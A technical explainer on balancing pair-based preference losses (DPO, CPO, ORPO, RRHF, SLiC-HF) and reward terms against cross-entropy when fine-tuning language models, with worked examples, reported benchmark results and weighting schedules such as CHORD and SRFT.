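Collecting the answers before training starts takes less compute than reinforcement learning. People or a reward model rank the answers, and the question answering model trains on the rankings by ordinary gradient descent, without sampling new answers during training. A loss on preference pairs replaces the reward term. The developer still has to balance this loss against cross-entropy, because the pair loss alone can make good answers less likely, while cross-entropy alone tends to make bad answers more likely along with the good ones.

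### How DPO turns a reward into a loss on pairs

The best-known pair loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. It starts from the formula for the reward-tilted reference $\pi_\star$, the best model for a known reward under a KL penalty. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which solves the formula for the reward instead:

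$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The probabilities of the optimal model therefore determine the reward, up to a constant for each question. DPO puts the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_\star$ and inserts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss for preference pairs. The constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

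$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training needs the ranked pairs and the frozen reference model $\pi_{ref}$, but no reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that $\pi_{ref}$ still imposes the KL penalty implicitly.

The derivation applies to a reward defined on every possible answer. A dataset of pairs contains two answers to each question, and the loss depends only on how those two compare, so it does not determine how likely either should be.

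Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −20, and the reference model is the starting model. Training then lowers the preferred answer's log-probability to −30 and the rejected answer's to −40. The gap between them grows from 0 to 10, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. The probability removed from the two answers has gone to other text, which nobody has judged.

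It may seem odd that this can happen, since the loss pushes the preferred answer up. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out the gradient, and a DPO step turns out to move the weights along $g_w - g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = |g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

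The two answers respond to the same question and often share much of their wording, so their gradients overlap, and lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the preferred one. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their dot product is 1.2, a small step along $g_w - g_l$ changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the rejected answer in proportion to 1.2 − 4 = −2.8.

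### What the cross-entropy term corrects

The remedy is to add cross-entropy on the preferred answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$L = L_{DPO} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{T_w},$$

where $T_w$ is the number of tokens in the preferred answer. In the general form of the combined loss, λ = 1/α. The next table returns to the example, for a preferred answer of 20 tokens with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The last three rows are different ways to open the same gap.

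| Outcome | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | Cross-entropy per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −20 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 1.693 |
| Both fall | −30 | −40 | 0.313 | 1.5 | 1.813 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −20 | −30 | 0.313 | 1.0 | 1.313 |
| Only the preferred answer rises | −10 | −20 | 0.313 | 0.5 | 0.813 |

DPO gives the last three outcomes the same loss. With cross-entropy added, the first of these has a higher loss than not training at all, and the one that makes the preferred answer more likely has the lowest. The gradients also favor making the preferred answer more likely. At the start, with these settings, the two terms happen to have the same strength, so the step runs along $2g_w - g_l$. The preferred answer's log-probability now changes by 2 − 1.2 = +0.8 and the rejected one's by 2.4 − 4 = −1.6.

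The cross-entropy correction weakens as answers get longer because cross-entropy is divided by the number of tokens. For a 100-token answer with the same log-probabilities, the combined loss still falls, from 0.893 to 0.613, when both answers become less likely. At α = 1, this happens for any answer longer than about 26 tokens. The ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but an α tuned on short answers may be too small for long ones.

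Pang and colleagues tested the term on questions with checkable answers, so their reward involves no human judgement. Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters wrote 30 worked solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem. They tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and used 1 throughout. They repeated the experiment on MATH, which contains competition problems, and on ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy in percent after one round of training.

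| Test | Starting model | Cross-entropy on correct solutions | DPO | Cross-entropy, then DPO | Both in one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 73.1 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss gives much higher accuracy than either term alone. It also beats training with cross-entropy first and then DPO. Changes in log-probability may explain why. Under DPO alone, correct solutions became less likely as training went on, especially after cross-entropy training. With the cross-entropy term added, they became more likely. The gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect solutions widened in every case, so the gap alone was a poor guide to accuracy.

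Of the three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge is the closest to ordinary question answering, and adding cross-entropy matters least there. The 1.3-point lead over staged training is about 15 of 1,172 questions, which could be due to chance. On MATH, most of the gain comes from cross-entropy, and DPO alone did not improve the model.

Pang and colleagues generated their pairs with the model itself, so both answers already had a reasonable probability. They do not know whether the cross-entropy term is necessary for answers from other sources, or how the method would do on tasks without a clear best answer, which is the usual situation when people judge explanations.

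It is also unclear whether a falling probability does harm. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO under which the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely while the model's performance improved. The developers still added the cross-entropy term because they thought such rapid changes in the output distribution might be unstable.

The cross-entropy term has since become a standard option. In his book, Lambert describes it as a way to keep the preferred text likely in absolute terms and notes that the same addition works for training reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a setting in TRL, a training library, that adds it to DPO with equal weights. Neither source reports new tests of the term. The experiments behind it date from 2023 and 2024, and none of them had people judge answers to open questions from systems trained with and without it.

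### Dropping the frozen reference model

DPO runs the frozen reference model alongside the model being trained, which doubles the memory and the computation for each token. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference with a uniform distribution, so the reference terms cancel and the pair loss compares the two answers' log-probabilities directly. That loss doesn't keep the model close to its starting point, so the cross-entropy term on the preferred answer has to do so. Both terms have a weight of 1.

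CPO was applied to a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Each of about 2,000 sentences per language pair had three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from the model itself. Two automatic quality models scored the translations, and the best became the preferred answer and the worst the rejected one. Adding a small number of translations ranked by people had little effect.

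Averaged over five languages on one of those quality models, the scores for translation out of English were 82.7 for the starting model, 82.1 for DPO, 84.7 for DPO with cross-entropy and 85.7 for CPO. For translation into English, they were 81.5, 81.4, 82.4 and 82.4, in the same order. Xu and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.24 on this scale agrees with human judgement 80% of the time. Adding cross-entropy to DPO raised the score by more than that for translation out of English (2.7 points) and by slightly less for translation into English (1.1 points).

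These scores may be biased because a model that helped choose the training data also produced them. Xu and colleagues retrained with pairs picked by only one quality model and found similar gains on the others. They also asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 for CPO. This shows that people liked the combined method, but not how much the cross-entropy term contributed.

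The choice of rejected answers mattered too. When the researchers made them by deleting and swapping words in the preferred translation, the score for translating out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1. The model seems to learn more from a rejected answer that is nearly right than from a scrambled one. If this carries over to question answering, plausible answers with one mistake should work better as rejected answers than obvious nonsense.

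*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also removed the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred answer plus a small penalty that compares the odds of the two answers. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty is $-\log \sigma(\log 1.5) = 0.51$. Hong and colleagues weighted the penalty at 0.1 to 0.25 on their main models. At a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.10 to the loss, compared with 0.69 from cross-entropy.

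They started from the opposite problem to DPO's. When they fine-tuned a small model with cross-entropy on preferred answers only, the rejected answers became more likely at nearly the same pace, and some became more likely than the preferred ones. Pang and colleagues saw the same on GSM8K. As before, the cause is that preferred and rejected answers share wording and weights, so training on the preferred answers also raises the probability of the rejected ones. The pair loss is kept to counter this. With the penalty added, the rejected answers became less likely, while the preferred ones stayed about as likely as under plain cross-entropy.

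Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 6.35% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers after ORPO, against 0.11% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78% after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Another GPT-4 model was the judge. However, the DPO baseline looks weak. The researchers' own fine-tuning and DPO runs on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters produced output that they could not evaluate. Their first Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 11.33%, against 10.99% for Zephyr-7B-β, a better-trained DPO model, and that difference is well within the margin of error. ORPO also made repeated answers to one question more alike than DPO did.

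### Ranking more than two answers

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used a reward model to rank six answers to each prompt, four from the starting model and two from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The ranking loss penalizes the model whenever a worse answer has a higher log-probability per token than a better one. It has no margin, so once the order is right the loss is zero and only cross-entropy on the highest-scoring answer trains the model. The two terms have equal weight. Weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking loss did worse in early trials.

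*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies a pair loss with a margin to summaries of Reddit posts. To produce the pairs, a ranking model trained on 64,000 human preferences compared eight sampled summaries of each post. The pair loss is zero once the preferred answer's log-probability is at least 1 higher than the other's. In the example above, −20 against −21 meets this condition, and so does −30 against −40. The cross-entropy term keeps the model near its fine-tuned starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but without needing a second copy of the weights.

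In the next table, $\ell$ is the log-probability of an answer under the model, $\bar{\ell}$ is that log-probability per token, $o$ is the log of the odds that ORPO uses, and $\ell^{ref}$ is the answer's log-probability under the frozen reference. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers. The weight is how heavily the pair or ranking loss counts relative to cross-entropy. A dash marks a run missing from the main experiments.

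| Method | Loss | Weight | Training data | Measure | Cross-entropy only | Pair loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO plus likelihood | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l-\ell_w^{ref}+\ell_l^{ref}))-\alpha\bar{\ell}_w$ | 1 | Model's solutions, checked by program | GSM8K accuracy | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l))-\ell_w$ | 1 | Translations, mostly ranked by quality models | Quality score, out of English | 82.4 | Lower than both | 85.7 |
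| ORPO | $-\bar{\ell}_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | 0.1–0.25 | UltraFeedback preference pairs | Phi-2 wins against GPT-4 | 0.11% | – | 6.35% |
| RRHF | $\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\bar{\ell}_i-\bar{\ell}_j)-\ell_{best}$ | 1 | Replies ranked by a reward model | Average reward | −1.14 | – | −1.03 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-\ell_w+\ell_l)-\lambda'\ell_{target}$ | Not stated | Summaries ranked by a model of human preferences | Wins against human summaries, by the ranking model | 65.4% | – | 85.5% |

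All five rows support adding a pair loss to cross-entropy, but only the first two support adding cross-entropy to a pair loss. Those two come from maths and translation with automatic scores.

### Which answer the cross-entropy term should teach

Four of these methods use the preferred or best-ranked answer as the target of the cross-entropy term. This removes the conflict between the reward and a fixed reference answer. Such conflicts are not rare, and in the data of Xu and colleagues, the human reference translation scored highest for only 17% to 27% of sentences, depending on the language.

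Zhao and colleagues tried both kinds of cross-entropy target. The ranking model ranked the trained model's output above human summaries 86.2% of the time when the targets were the original reference summaries, and 85.5% when they were the best-ranked samples. The choice made little difference there, so a developer without reference answers can also use the method.

A preferred answer is better than the other answer in its pair, but it may still be poor. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with cross-entropy on the replies that people had preferred in their dataset. The model's average reward fell from −1.18 to −1.46, because the preferred replies scored only −1.24, lower than the model's original replies. The cross-entropy term in a combined loss has the same weakness.

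### Folding the reward into the cross-entropy

Another cheap route has no separate reward term. It keeps cross-entropy and uses the score to change how much each text counts. In reward-weighted regression, the loss for a text made of segments $s^1, s^2, \dots$ (sentences, say) is

$$L = -\sum_i \exp\big(R(s^i)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(s^i \mid s^{<i}),$$

where $R$ scores a segment. Suppose the training data contain A, B and C from the toy case in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with rewards 0.2, 1.0 and 0.0. At β = 1 the weights are 1.22, 2.72 and 1.00. The loss is lowest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.12, which is exactly the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same β. If the data come from the reference model, the two methods aim at the same place, and this one gets there without sampling during training.

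Every weight is positive, so training pushes up even C, "The wind", whose probability falls only because the other answers are pushed up more. β now takes the place of λ. At β = 0.1 the weight of B is about 22,000 and that of C is 1, so a few high-scoring examples determine almost all of the update, including any that the reward model scored too high.

Conditional training keeps the cross-entropy loss unchanged and adds labels to the text. The developer puts a "good" marker before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trains on everything. In use, the system supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from it. In the toy data, only B gets the "good" marker at a threshold of 0.5, so a model that fits the data perfectly always answers B after that marker. The model still learns from the bad text, but as examples of what follows the "bad"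 marker. There is no λ to choose, but the threshold partly replaces it by setting how good a segment must be to get the "good" marker.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared these methods from the start of pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three aims were to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information, and write Python code that follows a style guide. A toxicity classifier and two other automatic checkers provided the scores, as stand-ins for human preferences. To check that the models could still write, they measured the KL divergence from GPT-3's output to each model, which in their experience detects repetition and loss of variety.

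Ordinary pretraining produced a model that generated text with an average toxicity of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. All the alternatives, including reward-weighted regression and filtering out bad documents, also reduced unwanted text, but only conditional training was among the best trade-offs between low scores for unwanted text and closeness to GPT-3 on all three tasks. Labelling single sentences or lines worked much better than labelling whole documents. When Korbak and colleagues applied conditional training only after ordinary pretraining, for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, it removed much less of the toxicity.

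These results are suggestive at best for question answering, because the models were tiny and the task did not involve questions. A binary label also suits toxicity better than it suits a choice between a good explanation and a slightly better one. Sentence labels might suit factual errors, since a sentence is either supported or not.

### Cost and quality against reinforcement learning

These methods save a lot of memory and time. Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF, which keeps one model in memory during training, with an earlier PPO system for the same task, which kept four of equal size: the model being trained, the reward model, the reference model and one that estimates the baseline. Both methods need roughly a million sampled summaries, but PPO has to draw them in small batches because the model changes after each, while SLiC-HF can draw them all in parallel before training starts.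 For RRHF, sampling took four to six hours on eight GPUs, and training took about as long. A version that sampled from the current model during training took about 30 hours.

People judged these methods about as good as PPO. In 100 comparisons, annotators preferred RRHF's reply 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with the rest ties. A 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model won 66% of comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter PPO model, but its summaries were about four words longer, and at equal length the two did about equally well. Hong and colleagues report that ORPO beat PPO in about 66% of comparisons on the largest model they tested, but they used a reward model as the judge and had trained PPO against a smaller one.

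None of these teams tried to get the best results from PPO. Zhao and colleagues reused the older system's published outputs, and Yuan and colleagues took their settings from a library. The comparisons show that a ranked loss can match PPO at moderate effort on small models, which is useful for a team with few machines, but they don't show how well either method can perform at its best.

The average reward of a model trained with RRHF was close to that of the best candidate answers in its training set, so the quality of the collected answers limits the result. Collecting new answers as the model improves raises this limit. When Pang and colleagues repeated their procedure with new pairs from each updated model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%, whereas doubling the pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%.

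Continuously refreshing the answers brings back the dangers of reinforcement learning. When Yuan and colleagues had RRHF sample from the current model, updating the sampler every 32 steps, the average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the text became far less predictable to a separate language model (its perplexity rose from about 14 to 64). The replies were friendly but empty, a string of thanks and offers of more help. Although it was in the loss throughout, the cross-entropy term did not prevent this, because its target was the highest-scoring answer, and those answers increasingly came from the drifting model itself. Adding a KL penalty against the frozen starting model brought the perplexity down to 20, with a reward of −0.86, still better than PPO's −1.03.

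## Setting the weight between the two terms

Published weights are hard to compare because the reward's effect on the model also depends on its range and on how the code adds up each loss over the tokens. For example, Paulus and colleagues used a λ of 624 for summaries, while InstructGPT's γ corresponds to a λ of about 0.036.

### Loss scale and gradient size

Suppose a training step uses a 20-token reference answer and a 200-token sampled answer whose reward is 0.5 above the baseline. The code can sum or average each loss over the answer's tokens, and this choice changes the multiplier on the gradient of each token's log-probability. The table shows the multipliers for λ = 1.

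| Cross-entropy term | Reward term | Multiplier, each reference token | Multiplier, each sampled token | λ that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Averaged | Summed | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Summed | Averaged | 1 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 20 |

With the same λ, a sampled token can count ten times as much as a reference token or 400 times less.

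The range of the reward has the same kind of effect. Replacing a reward from 0 to 1 with one from 0 to 10 makes the reward gradient ten times larger, as if λ had grown tenfold. Many recent systems avoid this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the reward's units. However, GRPO treats small and large differences alike. Two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 get multipliers of −1 and +1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0 and 1. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.02 may be mostly noise.

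Averaging can also go wrong when the code processes a batch in pieces. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that several open-source training libraries averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece holds 1,000 answer tokens and another 100, each token in the smaller piece counts ten times as much as one in the larger. In a combined loss, this error would make the balance between the terms vary from step to step with answer length.

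Song and colleagues set the balance through the data instead. Their trainer puts reference text and the model's own successful answers into one batch, applies the same loss to every token, and controls the share of tokens from each source. If reference answers average 50 tokens and sampled ones 500, equal shares require ten reference answers for each sampled one. This makes the weight easy to interpret, but this version cannot train against bad answers because no token has a negative weight.

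Whatever the convention, a developer can measure the two gradients by running the starting model on a few hundred questions, computing the gradient of each term separately at λ = 1, and recording their lengths and the angle between them. In the toy case, the cross-entropy push is (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), with length 0.62, and the reward push is (−0.1, +0.18, −0.08), with length 0.22. They are equally long at λ = 2.79. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.65, so the terms largely oppose each other and the choice of λ matters a good deal. If the cosine were near 1, almost any λ would train the model in the same direction.

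The lengths should come from gradients averaged over many samples. In the toy case, the reward gradient from a single sample has an average length of 0.30, about a third longer than the averaged gradient, because gradients from different samples partly cancel. A developer who measured single samples would overestimate the length of the reward gradient and set λ too low.

### Where the three-answer example comes to rest

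The earlier calculation for the tides question covered only the first update. To find where training ends, leave out the KL penalty and write the combined loss in terms of the three probabilities:

$$L = -\log p_A - \lambda\,(0.2\,p_A + 1.0\,p_B + 0.0\,p_C).$$

C, "The wind", earns nothing and is not the reference answer, so its probability goes to zero and $p_A = 1 - p_B$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $p_B$ is then

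$$\frac{dL}{dp_B} = \frac{1}{1-p_B} - 0.8\,\lambda.$$

If λ is 1.25 or less, the derivative is never negative for $p_B$ above zero, so the loss is lowest at $p_B = 0$ and the model ends up giving only A, "The Moon". If λ is above 1.25, the derivative is zero at $p_B = 1 - 1.25/\lambda$.

| λ | B's probability after the first step (start: 30%) | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
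| 1 | Falls | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Falls slightly | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 2.5 | Rises | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Rises | 25% | 75% |

At λ = 2, B's share falls on the first step but ends higher than it started. A developer who judged the weights from a very short run would reject this one because of the early drop, even though the drop is temporary.

The trained model gives the better answer, B, only if λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap between the rewards of B and A. Here the gap is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.25. With rewards of 2, 10 and 0, it would be 0.125. Above the threshold, the reference answer always keeps some probability, and at λ = 12.5 the model still answers "The Moon" one time in ten. If people liked the reference answer best, the trained model would always answer A, whatever the value of λ.

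The KL penalty also changes the balance. With β = 1 and λ = 2.5, the final probabilities are about 0.55 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.09 for C, whereas without the penalty the model is evenly split between A and B. A value of λ tuned at one β may therefore be wrong at another. Real networks have no such formula because all questions share the same parameters, but the reward gap and β still affect the balance.

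### Weights learned during training

Xiong and colleagues did not choose λ for DCN+. They adapted a method from Kendall and colleagues (2017), in which each loss has its own noise level σ and training adjusts the noise levels along with the model:

$$L = \frac{l_{CE}}{2\sigma_{CE}^2} + \frac{l_{reward}}{2\sigma_{reward}^2} + \log \sigma_{CE}^2 + \log \sigma_{reward}^2.$$

A large σ reduces the weight of its loss, and the logarithm stops σ from growing for ever. To see what weight results, take one loss $l$ and write $s$ for its σ². The expression $l/(2s) + \log s$ has the derivative

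$$-\frac{l}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{s},$$

which is zero at $s = l/2$. The weight on the loss, $1/(2s)$, is then $1/l$. If the cross-entropy is 2.0 and the reward loss is 0.5, their weights are 0.5 and 2, which gives λ = 4. If the cross-entropy then falls to 0.5 while the reward loss stays the same, λ falls to 1. The balance therefore moves towards imitation as the model gets better at imitating, which is the opposite of what most hand-made schedules do.

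The derivation works only for a positive loss. When $l = 0$, the expression is $\log s$, which falls without limit as $s$ approaches zero, so minimizing it pushes $s$ toward zero and the weight $1/(2s)$ grows without limit. When $l$ is negative, the expression falls even faster. Cross-entropy is never negative, but a reward loss can be. In DCN+ the loss is negative whenever the sampled span scores higher than the greedy one, and in the earlier "Warriors" example it is −0.38. Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.01 then takes the expression from −0.19 to −23.6 and multiplies the weight by 100 without any change in the answers.

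DCN+ still trained successfully. A greedy answer probably scores higher than a random sample most of the time, which would keep the average loss positive, and σ changes only a little at each step. The problem is worse with GRPO because the normalised rewards in each group sum to zero, so the average reward loss is zero on every batch.

Even with a positive loss, the learned weight depends on any constant added to the loss, although the constant doesn't change which answers the loss favors. If the average F1 is 0.8, a loss of 1 − F1 averages 0.2 and gets a weight of 5. A loss of 2 − F1 has the same average gradient but gets a weight of only 0.83. A reward model fitted to preference pairs has an arbitrary offset for every question, so its scores can't supply a meaningful loss value. A developer who wants an automatic weight would do better to divide each term by a running average of its gradient's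 length, because the offset does not affect the average gradient.

### Schedules that change the weight

Recent work mostly writes the combined loss with a weight μ between 0 and 1 on the cross-entropy term:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{reward} + \mu\,L_{CE},$$

so λ = (1 − μ)/μ. At μ = 0.9, λ is 0.11, and at μ = 0.05 it is 19. Training in stages, with supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second, is the case where μ is 1 and then switches once to 0. Methods that alternate between the two move μ back and forth. A constant μ keeps both terms active throughout, while a decaying μ replaces the single switch with a slope.

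The order of the training stages strongly affects accuracy. Fu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and averaged its accuracy over five maths tests. Reinforcement learning alone reached 49.4%, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 52.5%. The reverse order reached only 37.4%, or 38.3% with a KL constraint during the supervised stage. The model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was low after reinforcement learning and jumped when supervised training began. Every schedule described below therefore either puts more weight on supervised training early on or limits how far it can disturb the model.

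### CHORD

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of schedules in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*. They started with models that already followed instructions and took their reference answers from DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers. On maths, DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

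When they fine-tuned this model with cross-entropy alone, its maths accuracy dropped for a few epochs, recovered to above its starting level, and then declined slightly. They call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit". The model first loses its own way of answering before it has learned the new one, then settles into the new style, and finally fits a limited set of examples too closely. In staged training, the developer has to choose when to switch from supervised training to the reward, and the best time varied by task. A thorough supervised stage worked better for maths, while a single pass over the data worked better for tool use.

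Their method, CHORD, uses the μ formula with GRPO as the reward term and no KL penalty. Both losses are averages over tokens and GRPO normalises the reward, so μ has a reasonably clear meaning. In one version, CHORD-μ, μ decays from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there, so λ rises from 0.11 to 19. Runs with a constant μ all had lower rewards than the decaying version. Larger constant values such as 0.5 and 0.1 could do worse than reinforcement learning alone, and 0.02 did little harm but brought no significant gain. Zhang and colleagues think a constant weight makes the model keep accommodating two different styles of reasoning.

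With a decaying weight, reward still dipped at first, and maths answers grew to 6,081 tokens, nearly the length of DeepSeek-R1's. A single weight could not separate useful reasoning from verbosity, so the next version added a weight for each token of the reference answer. It multiplies each token's cross-entropy by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$.

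Plain cross-entropy pushes up the logit of the reference token by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, so the least likely tokens get the strongest push. With the extra weight, the push is $p(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of the reference token | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted by $p$ | Weighted by $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.221 | 0.148 |
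| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Weighting by $p$ alone, a form of importance sampling, also protects the model from very unlikely tokens. But Zhang and colleagues found that it made the model overconfident, with entropy falling sharply. This may be because weighting by $p$ pushes up a token that already has a probability of 0.9 almost as hard as plain cross-entropy does, as the table shows. They also tried giving larger weights to unlikely tokens. Accuracy on AMC, a set of competition problems, was then 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone in the same setting.

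CHORD-φ adds the token weight, which allowed μ to stay at 0.1 throughout. The next table gives accuracy in percent. AIME is a harder competition, MMLU-Pro covers exam questions in many subjects, and the tool-use column comes from a smaller model that has to call the right function.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
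| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Thorough supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD-φ beats staged training in every column, but the margins on AIME are about one point, and each year's exam has only 30 questions. CHORD-μ does worse on MMLU-Pro than reinforcement learning alone, so the decaying weight improved the trained skill but weakened broader knowledge.

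The token weight also weakens the whole cross-entropy term. Since $p(1-p)$ is never above 0.25, a μ of 0.1 with token weights acts like a μ of at most 0.025 without them. A constant μ of 0.02 without token weights did not clearly improve on reinforcement learning alone, so the gain probably comes from which tokens get more weight, not just from the smaller total weight.

The style of the reference answers mattered too. In the tool-use task, Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of a weaker model whose style was closer to the starting model's. Staged training improved from 76.1% to 77.7% and CHORD-μ from 77.6% to 78.1%, while CHORD-φ barely changed. This agrees with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting depends on how far the training text is from what the model would write. For question answering, it suggests using a smaller μ when the references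 are in an unfamiliar style, or rewriting them in the model's usual style.

### Weights that respond to the model

A schedule fixed in advance can't adjust to a model that learns faster or slower than expected. Zhang and colleagues tried an alternative on tool use, setting μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to zero if the result was negative. With a threshold of 0.5, a model earning 0.3 gets μ = 0.2, and one earning 0.5 or more trains on reward alone. That threshold reached 78.1%, close to the best result, while a threshold of 0.7 gave 75.6%, below reinforcement learning alone. The threshold still has to be chosen, and results seem to be as sensitive to it as to μ.

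SRFT, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses entropy instead of reward. If $H$ is the model's current entropy, the cross-entropy on the reference answers gets the weight

$$w_{CE} = 0.5\,e^{-H}.$$

SRFT gives the reference answers less weight as the model becomes more uncertain, from 0.5 at $H = 0$ to 0.18 at $H = 1$. The model's own correct answers get a weight of $0.1\,e^{H}$, which falls as the model becomes more certain and so slows the loss of variety. Incorrect answers keep a weight of 1. SRFT also groups the reference answers with the sampled answers when it computes the normalised rewards, so the references affect both terms.

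SRFT averaged 59.5% on the five maths tests and 62.5% on three tests outside maths, compared with 54.5% and 54.6% for the researchers' own staged training. To check the weighting, the researchers fixed each of the two weights at 1 in turn, and the maths average fell from 59.1% to 55.1% and 56.2%. (The paper gives SRFT's own maths average as both 59.5% and 59.1%.) The entropy rule never gives the cross-entropy term a weight above 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubles it. A constant 0.3 might have done as well as the rule, so this test does not show that entropy is a good guide.

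SRFT was designed for base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a tool-use model that already followed instructions, it scored 73.6%, below the 77.1% of reinforcement learning alone. They attribute the lower score to SRFT giving every token of an answer the same weight. They also found that a base model's reward rose steadily with a constant μ of 0.1. Developers therefore have more reason to keep the cross-entropy term small when fine-tuning an assistant that already follows instructions.

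*AMFT* (2025) uses the same μ formula but learns the schedule for μ during training. Jiang and colleagues call this meta-learning, which here means adjusting the balance to maximise performance. In principle this avoids the problem with learned noise levels, because the weight depends on performance and not on the size of a loss.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradients of both kinds of training in one form:

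$$\mathbb{1}_{stable}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{ref}}\;\hat{A}\;\nabla \pi_\theta.$$

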